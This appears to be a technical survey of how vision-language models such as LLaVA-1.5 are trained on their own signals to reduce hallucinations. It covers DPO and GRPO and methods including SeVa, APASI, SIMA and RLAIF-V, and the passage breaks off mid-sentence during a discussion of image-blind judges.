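# Self-alignment of multimodal models using signals they generate themselves

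## What self-alignment means for a model that sees and reads

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder. It takes a picture and a text, usually a question, and answers in text. Such models normally learn to follow instructions by training on examples that people or a larger commercial model wrote. Self-alignment methods continue this training with signals from the model itself, such as its answers about a corrupted copy of an image or the scores it gives its own answers. Their main attraction is lower cost. Human labels are expensive, and a stronger model to learn from may be expensive too, or may not exist.

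*Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work and distinguishes self-improvement from self-refinement, in which a model rereads and corrects its answer without changing its weights. Self-improvement changes the weights by training the model on data it helped to produce. The model generates data, a procedure sorts better answers from worse ones, and an optimizer updates the weights. Sorting is the most difficult step, because a model that could reliably recognize its own mistakes would presumably make fewer of them.

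### From pixels to words

Most open vision-language models follow the design of LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). LLaVA joins two existing models, an image encoder and a language model, with a new connector. The image encoder comes from CLIP, a fairly small model trained to match images with captions. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns them into a grid of vectors, Z. The connector is a single matrix, W, that converts these vectors to the length of the language model's word vectors, giving H = W·Z. The language model then takes H and the question as one sequence and produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

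Much of the self-alignment literature starts from LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the image size to 336 pixels a side, which gives a 24 by 24 grid, or 576 vectors per image. *Imp* (2024) puts the encoder at 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 7 or 13 billion for the whole model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, another frequent starting point, has the same three parts, but *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that first groups neighbouring patches in fours to shorten the sequence. Newer models differ more in training than in architecture. Qwen3.5 learns from mixed text, images and video instead of adding vision to a finished text model, but according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) its visual tokens still go into the stream of language tokens.

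LLaVA's training had two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and trained only W, on 595,000 captioned images. In the second, they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. A text-only GPT-4 generated these examples from captions and object coordinates, without the images, but worded the conversations as if it could see them. So before any self-training begins, a LLaVA model has learned to talk about images partly from text generated without access to them.

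### Why the answer can ignore the picture

The language model has already learned from a great deal of text which words tend to follow which, and these patterns often produce the right answer to a question about a photograph. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) traces many errors to this separate pre-training, which leads the model to favour what it has memorized, or the wording of the question, over the image. The typical result is a hallucination, a statement in the answer that the image contradicts or does not support.

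*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a beach where some women play soccer and some men play volleyball. Asked to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a model may well write "volleyball". To find where the failure occurs, the researchers asked simpler questions about the same pictures. When Google's small Gemma 3 4B stuck to a wrong guess, it still recognized the relevant activity 92.9% of the time and the correct pairing of people and activity 87.5% of the time. But it rejected the false pairing in only 16.1% of these cases, compared with 59.8% of cases where the image had corrected its guess. Part of this pattern may be a bias toward "yes", since the false pairing is the only question whose right answer is "no". *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found such a bias by replacing an object in the image with a different one and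 asking about the original. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" 63% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-4B did so 27% of the time.

Edited pictures make it easier to isolate the habit of giving the familiar answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on altered pictures of familiar things, asking, for example, whether a five-legged puma had four legs. The models were right on every original picture and on about a quarter of the altered ones. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 such pairs. It counted correctly on 138 of the original images and 6 of the edited ones. They then trained small classifiers to predict the count from the model's intermediate layers. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a classifier could recover the true one.

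This finding matters for self-alignment because a model's own signals cannot supply visual evidence that never entered the model. If the evidence is there but isn't reflected in the answer, training might teach the model to use it. Zhou and colleagues raised accuracy on such images from 11.6% to 65.2% by further training, but they used correct counts from outside the model, as they did for the classifiers. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the model can find the same evidence without help.

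These models do not ignore images in general. On the questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored 40–69% with the picture and 5–9% without it. Guessing works better on the multiple-choice questions of *HumanVQA* (2026), where scores were 57–94% with the image and 49–60% without it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that removing the images hardly changed the score on some tasks and lowered it by up to 60 percentage points on others. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) offers the simplest explanation, that the language habit often predicts the answer better than the pixels do and relying on it raises benchmark scores. Ordinary photographs mostly show ordinary things, so a model loses little accuracy by guessing unless the image contains something unusual, such as a fifth leg.

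### What "alignment" refers to

Alignment here mostly means that a model's answer agrees with the image, whereas in AI safety the word usually means that a system acts in accordance with human intentions or values. Amirloo and colleagues describe agreement with the image as a primary objective of alignment for multimodal models, and most of the methods aim at it. A model that correctly reads the label on a bottle of chemicals and then explains how to misuse the contents still meets this standard.

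The broader meaning is more common in text-only research. *Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) had a language model describe a helpful and a harmful agent and answer questions in both roles, then used the difference between the two sets of answers to steer the model's internal states. The tests included resistance to prompts that try to extract harmful content. Vision-language research has inherited terms such as "preference" and "reward" from text-only work. These terms suggest that a person chose the preferred answer, but often an automatic rule selected it as the likely better match for the picture.

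### Learning from pairs: DPO

Two training methods do most of the work in this field. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from preference pairs, that is, two answers to the same input with one marked as better. The older procedure fitted a separate reward model to such pairs and then trained the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss function can replace both steps:

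$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The input x consists of an image and a question, y_w is the preferred answer, and y_l is the rejected one. D is the set of pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The ratio ρ(y) = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is above 1 if training has made the answer more likely and below 1 if less likely. The function σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

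In the beach example, "soccer" is preferred and "volleyball" is rejected. Suppose the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Some steps later, the model gives "soccer" 0.4 and "volleyball" 0.3. The ratios are now 2 and 0.5, and their logarithms are 0.693 and −0.693, which differ by 1.386. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.1386) = 0.626. With β = 0.5, the same shift would give a loss of 0.405, so a larger β lets the model reach a given loss while staying closer to the reference model.

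β log(π_θ/π_ref) acts as the model's implicit reward for an answer, and the loss gives the most weight to pairs that this reward ranks in the wrong order. *IRIS* (2026) uses this reward as a self-generated signal, so that the model selects its own training pairs.

The image appears in the loss only as part of the input x. If preferred answers are longer than rejected ones, the model can lower its loss by writing longer answers without using the image. Whether it learns to use the image therefore depends on how a method constructs its preference pairs.

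### Learning from groups: GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no pairs. The model samples several answers to one question, a rule or another model gives each a reward, and training makes above-average answers more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematics in text. Its point was to save memory: earlier reinforcement learning trained a second network, often as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer one should expect, and GRPO uses the group's average instead. The advantage of answer i is

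$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

where r_i is the reward of answer i, and r̄ and s_r are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token of the answer receives this same advantage. A positive value raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. The full objective also limits the size of each step and penalizes distance from a reference model.

Suppose the model answers the beach question four times, giving the correct answer, "soccer", once and "volleyball" three times. With an answer key, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so "soccer" gets an advantage of 1.73 and each "volleyball" gets −0.58. Without a key, majority voting can supply a pseudo-label by treating the most frequent answer as correct. The rewards become 0, 1, 1, 1, so each "volleyball" gets 0.58 and "soccer" gets −1.73. The calculation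 is the same, but training now reinforces the wrong answer.

Two properties of the formula matter for self-training. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) notes this limitation for tasks that are too easy or too hard. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to groups in which most answers are right or most are wrong. A single right answer out of four gets an advantage of 1.73, while two right answers out of four get 1 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses a variant that drops the division, but this gives less weight to rare successes on hard questions.

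### Text-only forerunners, and the trouble with a better teacher

Training a model on its own output began with text. In Self-Instruct (2022), Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a small set of human-written tasks, had it write thousands more with answers, filtered them, and trained the same model on what remained. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues extended the idea with self-rewarding language models, in which one model wrote several answers to a prompt and graded them itself. The best and worst answers became a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model repeated the cycle. The idea was defined more loosely when it was applied to images. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023) calls LLaVA's recipe a self-instruct method, although GPT-4 wrote the data and a different model was trained on it.

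A stronger model is often the safer source of correct training data, but its examples may not match what the model in training would write. For POVID, a widely used dataset, GPT-4V created the rejected answers by inserting plausible mistakes into 17,000 reference answers. If the model in training would almost never make those mistakes, DPO lowers an already tiny probability and leaves the model's actual errors uncorrected. Preferred answers have a similar problem. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that the pull toward the reference model hinders learning from answers that are far from what that model would write. Amirloo and colleagues add that even pairs drawn from the model being trained become outdated as it changes during training.

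Self-alignment can use an outside judge. A 2025 paper on direct preference optimization (DPO) uses an outside expert to correct the model's own answers, then makes both the original and corrected versions likely outputs of the model before applying DPO. With 4,800 examples, this method cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, by a further 13.26% compared with the previous best method, which used 16,000. The benefit seems to come more from using answers the model wrote than from the choice of judge.

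Self-grading has a more obvious flaw, because both answers in a pair may contain the same hallucination. *IRIS* argues that noisy pairs still help as long as the better answer is ranked higher more often than not, because DPO learns from comparisons. That is reasonable on average, but it is least reassuring where the model's language habit is strongest, because there the model may well rank the familiar wrong answer first.

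### What the word "self" leaves out

Every method in this literature relies on some outside help. Deng and colleagues rank methods on a scale from level 0, where humans collect and sort all the data, to level 5, where the model generates even its own images. At level 3, the model collects its own data but uses outside tools to check or alter it. At level 4, it does everything except supply the images. Few methods reach level 5, because most vision-language models cannot produce images. Listing what each method takes from outside is more informative than a single scale, because a method can give up one kind of help and keep another.

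| Outside ingredient | What it supplies | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Curated images, often with questions | The material to practise on | Someone has already picked clear pictures and answerable questions |
| Reference answers | A correct answer, for use as the preferred one or as a check | Part of the training is then ordinary supervised learning |
| CLIP, or another small scoring model | A number for how well a text matches an image | It offers a second look at the picture, with blind spots of its own |
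| A stronger judge or teacher | Rankings, corrections or whole answers | Some of the gain may be the teacher's ability passed on |

CLIP is a less independent check on LLaVA than it appears, because LLaVA's image encoder is also a CLIP encoder. The scorer may therefore miss the same details as the encoder.

The starting model's earlier training is also outside help, though papers seldom count it. LLaVA had already trained on 158,000 examples from GPT-4 before anyone tried to align it with its own signals. Deng and colleagues note that the process stalls unless the starting model has some basic skills, such as connecting words to the right parts of a picture.

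How much a model must do for itself to count as self-aligned is partly a matter of convention. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) requires only that the system provide at least one of the tasks, the feedback or the update rule. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the source of rewards separately from the source of tasks, and stresses that people still set the objectives however little they supervise. It also warns that as feedback relies less on independent evidence, it becomes easier to exploit and its errors become more correlated. Removing an outside source of supervision therefore saves resources but also removes a check on the method. The extreme case is collapse, in which the reward a model assigns itself stays high or rises while its accuracy or variety falls.

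### The measures

Five benchmarks turn up again and again in reports of gains, and none is free of weaknesses.

- CHAIR counts the objects that a caption mentions but the image does not contain, either as a share of all objects mentioned or as the share of captions with at least one such error, so lower is better.
- POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in the picture.
- MM-Vet poses open questions that combine skills such as recognition, reading text and arithmetic, and GPT-4 grades the replies.
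- MathVision consists of problems with figures from real mathematics competitions.
- MathVerse presents each mathematics problem in six versions, which move information from the text into the diagram, to test whether a model reads the diagram at all.

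## Learning from altered images: SeVa

SeVa (self-supervised visual preference alignment) creates training data by assuming that a model will answer questions about a picture less well when the picture has been altered. In *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5 answer each question twice, once with the original picture and once with an altered copy. They treated the answer based on the original as the better one, without using a person, an answer key or a stronger model to check that it was.

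### One question through the procedure

Many of SeVa's training questions are about book covers, such as "Who is the author of this book?" Suppose the cover shows the name Anna Keller.

1. The model sees the clean cover and answers "Anna Keller".
2. A program adds random noise to a copy of the cover. Shown this copy and the same question, the model answers "Anne Miller".
3. The program compares the answers and would discard the pair if they were identical. They differ, so "Anna Keller" becomes the preferred answer and "Anne Miller" the rejected one.
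4. DPO trains the model on this pair, with the clean cover as the input for both answers.

The last step doesn't use the noisy copy. The model learns that "Anne Miller" is a poor answer to the clean cover, and since that name came largely from guesswork, training should make such guesses less likely. If the model had also misread the clean cover, the pair would have trained it toward a wrong name, and no step would have caught the error.

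Zhu and colleagues drew 16,000 image-question pairs, half from TextVQA (text in photographs) and half from OCR-VQA (book covers). They discarded pairs for which the model gave the same answer to the clean and altered images, which left about 8,000. Training on eight GPUs took 0.7 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3 hours for the 13-billion-parameter model. LLaVA-1.5 had already been trained on both datasets, including the correct answers, during instruction tuning. SeVa does not use those answers, but because the model has already seen them, its answers to the clean images are probably better than they would be for images it had not seen.

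The MM-Vet score rose from 30.5 to 37.2 for the smaller model and from 35.4 to 41.0 for the larger. On LLaVA-Bench, another set of open questions graded by GPT-4, the gains were 8.8 and 9.4 points. The gains were modest on POPE (0.8 and 1.5 points) and on the multiple-choice test MMBench (1.3 and 1.0). On GQA, which requires short answers, the smaller model's score fell from 62.0 to 60.7.

A comparison with ordinary supervised training shows the same pattern. Supervised training on 102,000 labelled examples from the same two collections matched SeVa's POPE score of 86.7 and nearly matched its MMBench score, but reached only 32.5 on MM-Vet. SeVa's advantage over labelled data is therefore almost entirely on MM-Vet, which GPT-4 grades.

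### How strong the alteration has to be

Zhu and colleagues repeated the training of the 7-billion-parameter model with six image alterations. AutoAugment is a ready-made set of changes to colour and geometry, and the MoCo mixture comes from an earlier method for training image encoders. Diffusion noise adds random values to the pixels in many small steps, and more steps make the alteration stronger.

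| Alteration behind the rejected answers | MM-Vet | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SeVa training | 30.5 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Mirror flip | 33.7 | 64.4 | 86.7 |
| Random crop, resized | 33.8 | 65.5 | 86.8 |
| AutoAugment | 35.0 | 65.4 | 86.5 |
| MoCo mixture | 37.0 | 65.2 | 86.6 |
| Diffusion noise, weaker | 37.2 | 65.6 | 86.7 |
| Diffusion noise, stronger | 34.6 | 65.2 | 86.6 |

Even the mirror flip helped, although it removes nothing from the picture. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it makes text harder to read, which is plausible for questions about text. DPO on almost any two differing answers may also shift the model's style in a way GPT-4 scores more highly. A control run with both answers from the clean picture could separate these explanations, but the ablation doesn't include one.

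Diffusion noise worked best at roughly 500 to 800 steps. With too little noise, the model either repeats its answer, and the pair is discarded, or rewords it, and DPO trains a preference for one wording over another.

Too much noise makes the pair too easy. Let Δ be the difference log ρ(y_w) − log ρ(y_l) from the DPO loss, which measures how much more training has favoured the preferred answer than the rejected one. The next update weights the pair in proportion to σ(−βΔ), which starts at 0.5 because Δ starts at 0. If the rejected answer is clearly wrong, the model can quickly make it less likely. With SeVa's β of 0.1, σ(−βΔ) falls to about 0.05 once Δ reaches 30, and the pair then has little effect on the model. Zhu and colleagues found that noisier images produced a larger βΔ during training.

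A model may also learn something irrelevant from an easy pair. Amirloo and colleagues found that answers to very noisy images tend to mention the blurriness. A model can learn to avoid such remarks about clear images without getting better at reading them. The researchers also found it hard to choose one noise level for all images. Their method, BDHS, hides a random share of the image vectors from the language model, as much as 99% in their final setting. It keeps the opening words of each preferred sentence, has the model finish the sentence using the remaining vectors, and tries again if the result is too similar to the original according to an outside sentence-comparison model.

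With 5,000 such pairs, LLaVA-1.6-7B improved from 86.4 to 88.8 on POPE and from 80.9 to 86.3 on LLaVA-Bench, but its MM-Vet score fell from 43.9 to 43.4. However, BDHS relies on more outside help than SeVa because it took its preferred answers from reference data. HSCR, a method for medical models, also creates rejected answers by degrading the model's visual input.

More data helped SeVa with every type of question tested. With only GQA questions, which seldom involve reading text, its MM-Vet score rose from 31.4 with 2,000 unfiltered pairs to 35.9 with 16,000. The gain depended just as much on the rank, or size, of the small added matrices (LoRA) that SeVa trains instead of all the model's weights. Rank limits how far the model can change. The MM-Vet score was 32.8 at rank 64, peaked at 37.2 at rank 1,024, and fell to 33.5 at rank 2,048.

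### Is the altered answer really worse?

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested the assumption behind SeVa without training any models. They gave models images altered with random noise, two kinds of blur, snow or fog. On TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 58.2 with clean images and between 53.2 and 57.1 with altered ones. But on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, all five alterations raised its score, from 23.3 to between 24.1 and 24.8. Noise and blur also raised its score on the illustrated questions of ScienceQA, by less than a point.

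Xing and colleagues suggest that degrading an image can focus the model's attention on the relevant part of it. Their attention maps fit that idea, but the model gets three in four MathVista questions wrong, so a one-point gain may be luck. Results for the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-3B fit SeVa's assumption better. Defocus blur cut its TextVQA score from 77.9 to 54.2, and its scores on mathematics and science mostly fell too.

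A small drop in accuracy implies a weak training signal. If an alteration lowers accuracy by four points, then among 100 pairs of answers, those where only the clean answer is right outnumber those where only the altered answer is right by about four. In the remaining pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong. SeVa's noise is probably harsher than the noise in these tests, which would widen this margin, but Zhu and colleagues did not report how often the clean answer was better. SeVa's use of text-reading questions probably keeps the margin positive, which is enough for the argument about noisy pairs in *IRIS*. A positive margin is less certain for other questions, and TITA, the method of *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025), labels answers from altered images the opposite way.

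A correctly ordered pair may still contain two mediocre answers. In *Beyond Human Data* (2025), Tan, Cao and colleagues argue that noise often leaves the answers too alike, and that harsher noise risks unstable training. They instead improved the preferred answer by having the model revise it using its own description of the image. In one round of training on questions the model wrote itself, noise alone raised the MM-Vet score from 31.7 to 33.7, and noise plus revision raised it to 34.4. Revision also lowered the share of AMBER descriptions containing a hallucination from 34.4% to 31.4%.

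### Could longer answers explain the gain?

After SeVa training, the models wrote longer answers on both GPT-4-graded benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues took this as a sign of more detailed and meaningful answers, but research on text-only models gives reason for caution. Park and Ermon (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO readily exploits length, and they describe GPT-4's bias toward long answers as well known. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that DPO's gains shrank but did not disappear when the comparison adjusted for length.

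*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that a length gap between preferred and rejected answers skews the DPO objective, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. SeVa's pairs may well have such a gap, since a clear picture gives the model more to describe, but Zhu and colleagues did not report the answers' lengths.

Independent tests of the released models suggest that response length partly explains SeVa's results. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of captions naming at least one absent object rose from 51.2% to 54.6% for the smaller model and from 48.0% to 59.8% for the larger. On AMBER, the descriptions also covered slightly more of the real objects. Fu and colleagues attribute the increase in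 hallucination to SeVa's training data, which consists mostly of questions rather than requests for descriptions. Longer responses would have a similar effect, since they also found that LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates more when allowed to write more.

But length can't explain the gain on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, where Tan and colleagues measured a rise in accuracy from 71.7% to 79.3%. The score on the text-reading part of MM-Vet also rose, from 21.9 to 29.9, and a long answer there is not much use if the model misreads the text. Using one fixed version of GPT-4 as the grader and averaging three runs, they confirmed most of the overall MM-Vet gain, measuring 5.3 points compared with the original 6.7. On LLaVA-Bench they measured a gain of 3.7 points instead of 8.8. SeVa seems to have improved how the model reads images, though some of its reported gain reflects the grader and the length of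 the answers. Park and Ermon's correction for length in DPO would be a natural way to measure how much length contributed.

### APASI: writing the mistake in

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, objected that corrupted images do not reproduce the mistakes models actually make. Their method, APASI, alters the text instead of the image. The model's description of an image becomes the preferred answer. The model then replaces part of that description with an invented sentence to create the rejected answer.

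In one example, the description begins with a man holding a kite in a courtyard and goes on to say that he seems to enjoy being outdoors. APASI counts which objects appear together across all the model's descriptions, then picks a table, which is missing from this description but often appears with the objects it mentions. APASI gives the model the preceding text and the words "There is a table", without the image, and the model completes the sentence by saying that the table is nearby, possibly for holding the kite. This sentence replaces the one about the man's enjoyment. By default, APASI replaces a fifth of the sentences, usually one per description. It never replaces the first sentence, and it more often replaces later ones, where hallucinations are more common.

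The choice of object matters a lot. With LLaVA-1.5-7B and 23,000 pairs, the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image fell from 51.0% to 38.1%, but only to 44.4% with random objects. When the model received no object, the share rose to 66.7%, because the model without the image often wrote something true. In the kite example, it wrote that the kite was flying high, which Lu and colleagues count as correct. Swapping single words reduced the share only to 49.6%, because it produced absurdities such as a man holding a car with long streamers.

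APASI has a similar problem with weak and strong noise. Replacing 10% of the sentences left about half the descriptions unchanged and barely helped (49.2%), while replacing 60% made the pairs too easy (46.4%). Three rounds of training that lowered the replacement rate from 60% to 40% and then 20% brought the share down to 31.7%, and a single round with 130,000 pairs brought it down to 23.2%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model, the share fell from 44.4% to 23.8% with the basic recipe.

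APASI replaces the assumption that a worse view produces a worse answer with the assumption that an object missing from the model's description is also missing from the picture. This is risky because APASI selects objects that usually appear with others in the picture, so they are often there too. If the courtyard does contain a table that the model failed to mention, DPO trains the model to leave out an object it could have seen. Lu and colleagues show examples in which the trained model still names the main objects, but they don't report how many real objects its captions cover.

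Replacing only one sentence probably keeps the two answers close in length, so verbosity is a less likely explanation for APASI's results. The text before the replaced sentence is identical in both answers, so its probabilities cancel in the DPO loss, and the comparison starts at the invented object. After training, hiding the image changed the model's word predictions more than before, which suggests that the model relied more on the image.

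However, the benefits are narrower than SeVa's. The basic recipe raised the MM-Vet score by 3.0 points but brought no improvement in reading text or in mathematics, and the POPE score fell from 85.9 to 85.6. When Lu and colleagues had the models describe the image before answering, the POPE scores were 86.9 before training and 87.0 after.

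## Letting the model judge its own answers: SIMA, RLAIF-V and Vision-SR1

SeVa and APASI fix in advance which of two answers counts as better, based on how each was produced, without evaluating the answers themselves. The alternative is to have the model write several answers under normal conditions and then pick the best one. This avoids artificial mistakes, but the training can only be as good as the model's judgment.

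### SIMA: ranking two answers against a reference

SIMA is the method of Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*. It takes 17,000 prompts from LLaVA's instruction data and has LLaVA-1.5 answer each one twice. One answer comes from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and the other from sampling, which leaves some of the choice to chance. The same model then receives the image, the question, both answers and a critic prompt with three criteria:

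- whether the answer describes the objects accurately and avoids inventing others
- whether it gets the relationships between objects right
- whether it gets their attributes right

The prompt includes two worked examples of the expected format. The model writes a short reason and names the better answer, and DPO then trains the model on the resulting pair.

The prompt also contains the reference answer from the instruction data, along with an instruction to choose the answer "better aligned with the ground truth". A judge could therefore do most of the judging by comparing the two answers with the reference, without using the image. GPT-4 wrote these references without access to the images. Wang and colleagues still describe SIMA as needing no external models or data, because LLaVA had already trained on the references.

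To test the judge, the researchers ranked 500 pairs of answers by hand. SIMA's choices matched theirs on 89.8% of pairs, or 78.2% without the three criteria, while GPT-4V's matched on 95.6%. The researchers preferred the second answer in 317 pairs, so a judge that always picked the second would have scored 63.4%. In a published example of a market scene, the judge rightly rejects a description that mentions a cell phone. But its stated reason includes the false claim that the reference doesn't mention a backpack. The reference describes a man wearing one, and the winning description includes a backpack too.

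For LLaVA-1.5-7B, SIMA cut the share of captions naming an absent object from 50.8% to 40.9%. The 13B model improved less, from 48.6% to 45.8%. Gains elsewhere were small, such as 30.5 to 31.6 on MM-Vet. Without the criteria, the 7B model's share of such captions still fell to 41.5%, so the criteria raised agreement with humans by 11.6 points but lowered this share by only another 0.6 points. That fits the argument in *IRIS* that noisy pairs can still help. The criteria mattered more on Mementos, which tests models on image sequences. There, the score for naming objects rose from 39.3 to 41.6 without the criteria and to 46.1 with them.

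Wang and colleagues also tried using the references as the preferred answers and the model's own answers as the rejected ones, but this reduced the caption error only to 47.3%. The references were evidently more useful for ranking the model's own answers than as text to imitate.

### RLAIF-V: one claim at a time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, do without reference answers and give the judge an easier task. Their procedure has five steps.

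1. The model answers the same prompt several times with the same settings, so the answers differ in content more than in style.
2. A text-only language model splits each answer into factual claims, leaves out opinions, and turns every claim into a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
3. The judge sees the image and one question at a time, and a program records the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
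4. The program counts the claims for which "no" is more likely. If this number is n_rej, the answer's score is S = −n_rej.
5. The answer with the higher score becomes the preferred one. DPO trains on at most two pairs per prompt, and the updated model writes new answers for the next round.

An answer with six claims, two of them rejected, scores −2, so it ranks below an answer with five claims, one of them rejected, which scores −1.

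Human evaluators accepted 96.7% of the rankings when LLaVA-NeXT 34B judged the answers claim by claim, compared with 66.7% when it scored whole answers. (They also accepted ties, so these figures aren't comparable with SIMA's.) Yu and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each set of rankings and measured the share of its descriptions that contained a hallucinated object on the benchmark Object HalBench. The share was 54.5% before training, 53.1% after training on the whole-answer rankings, and 20.6% after training on the claim-by-claim rankings.

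These experiments used a stronger judge, but in another, OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, judged its own answers for four rounds of 4,000 prompts each. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. On MHumanEval, where people check 146 answers for any kind of hallucination, the rate fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. General ability did not suffer, since the score on the multiple-choice benchmark MMStar rose from 39.7 to 40.9. The only other model involved was the splitter, a Llama 3 8B trained on examples from the 70-billion-parameter version, and it was not given the images. This is good evidence that a model's visual judgments can improve its own answers.

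However, covering more of the picture never raises an answer's score, so the safest answer makes few claims. Yu and colleagues keep the average difference in length between preferred and rejected answers below one word, which prevents the model from learning simply to write less. But the splitter discards opinions, so an answer can stay the same length while replacing some claims with remarks about, for example, a peaceful atmosphere. Scoring by the share of rejected claims instead of their number would reduce this advantage, but when the researchers tried it, agreement with humans fell to 83.3%.

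### Why checking can be easier than writing

Once a model has described a kitchen, the language patterns it has learned make it likely to mention a wall clock next, whether or not the photograph shows one. Asking about the clock in a separate question removes most of that context. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this example, in which the model included a non-existent clock in its caption, then answered "No" when asked whether the image contained one.

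Such answers are unreliable because LLaVA-1.5 is biased toward "yes". This bias does less harm in RLAIF-V, which compares answers with each other, because a judge that is equally lenient toward all of them may still rank them correctly. But a lenient judge rejects fewer false claims, so it has fewer differences to rank the answers by.

The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at checking answers than at writing them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured it in text-only models as the improvement a model gains from its own verification. Small models, including Llama 2 7B, gained nothing with nearly every checking method. With some methods, the relative gain grew steadily with the computation used in pre-training. A method that works for a large model may therefore fail for a small one.

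On questions about images, a model can be worse at judging answers than at producing them. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five vision-language models that had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Each model answered mathematical questions about images four or eight times, and the final answer was either the majority vote or the model's own choice among its answers. Voting scored higher in 19 of the 20 comparisons. On geometry questions, VLAA-Thinker-3B scored 44.2% with a single answer, 46.4% with a vote among four, and 27.5% when it chose the best of four itself, partly because it tended to solve the problem again instead of choosing.

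Wu and colleagues also hid the image from the model while it judged. They emphasize that this sometimes improved judging, as when R1-VL-7B went from 59.3% to 63.8% on MathVista. But across all 20 comparisons, hiding the image helped in ten and hurt in nine, so it made no consistent difference. This is still a poor result, because a model judging answers about images should do better when it can see them.

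The two sets of findings are compatible because some answers are harder to check than others. Checking whether a picture contains a clock is simple, but checking the answer to a geometry problem may require solving it. RLAIF-V breaks judging into many simple recognition tasks, and its advantage probably shrinks where an answer cannot be broken up in this way. Judging is also limited by how well the judge perceives the image. According to *When to Rethink* (2026), larger outside judges generally improved the answers of Qwen2.5-VL more than smaller ones did.

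A model also tends to accept its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that medical models often approved wrong answers, and that when one model both answered and checked, its errors in the two tasks were substantially linked. Later systems try to weaken this link, for instance by combining a frozen judge with voting or, in RISE, by adding a supervisor.

### Judges that barely use the image

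*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reason to distrust these judges. The study used two benchmarks in which people had chosen the better of two answers about an image, and had models choose between the same answers with and without the image. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across the six judges compared, the image never added more than about four percentage points, and two judges did slightly better without it on one benchmark.

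The judges rated answers mostly by how informative they were, meaning how much explanation, detail and context they added to a minimal reply. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park. One answer is that the picture doesn't show the name. The other is a name, with the claim that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the second answer, although the same model, asked the question directly, replies that the name can't be determined.

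To measure this bias, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o read the question and both answers without the image and decide which answer was more informative. They then divided the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer. The informativeness bias is

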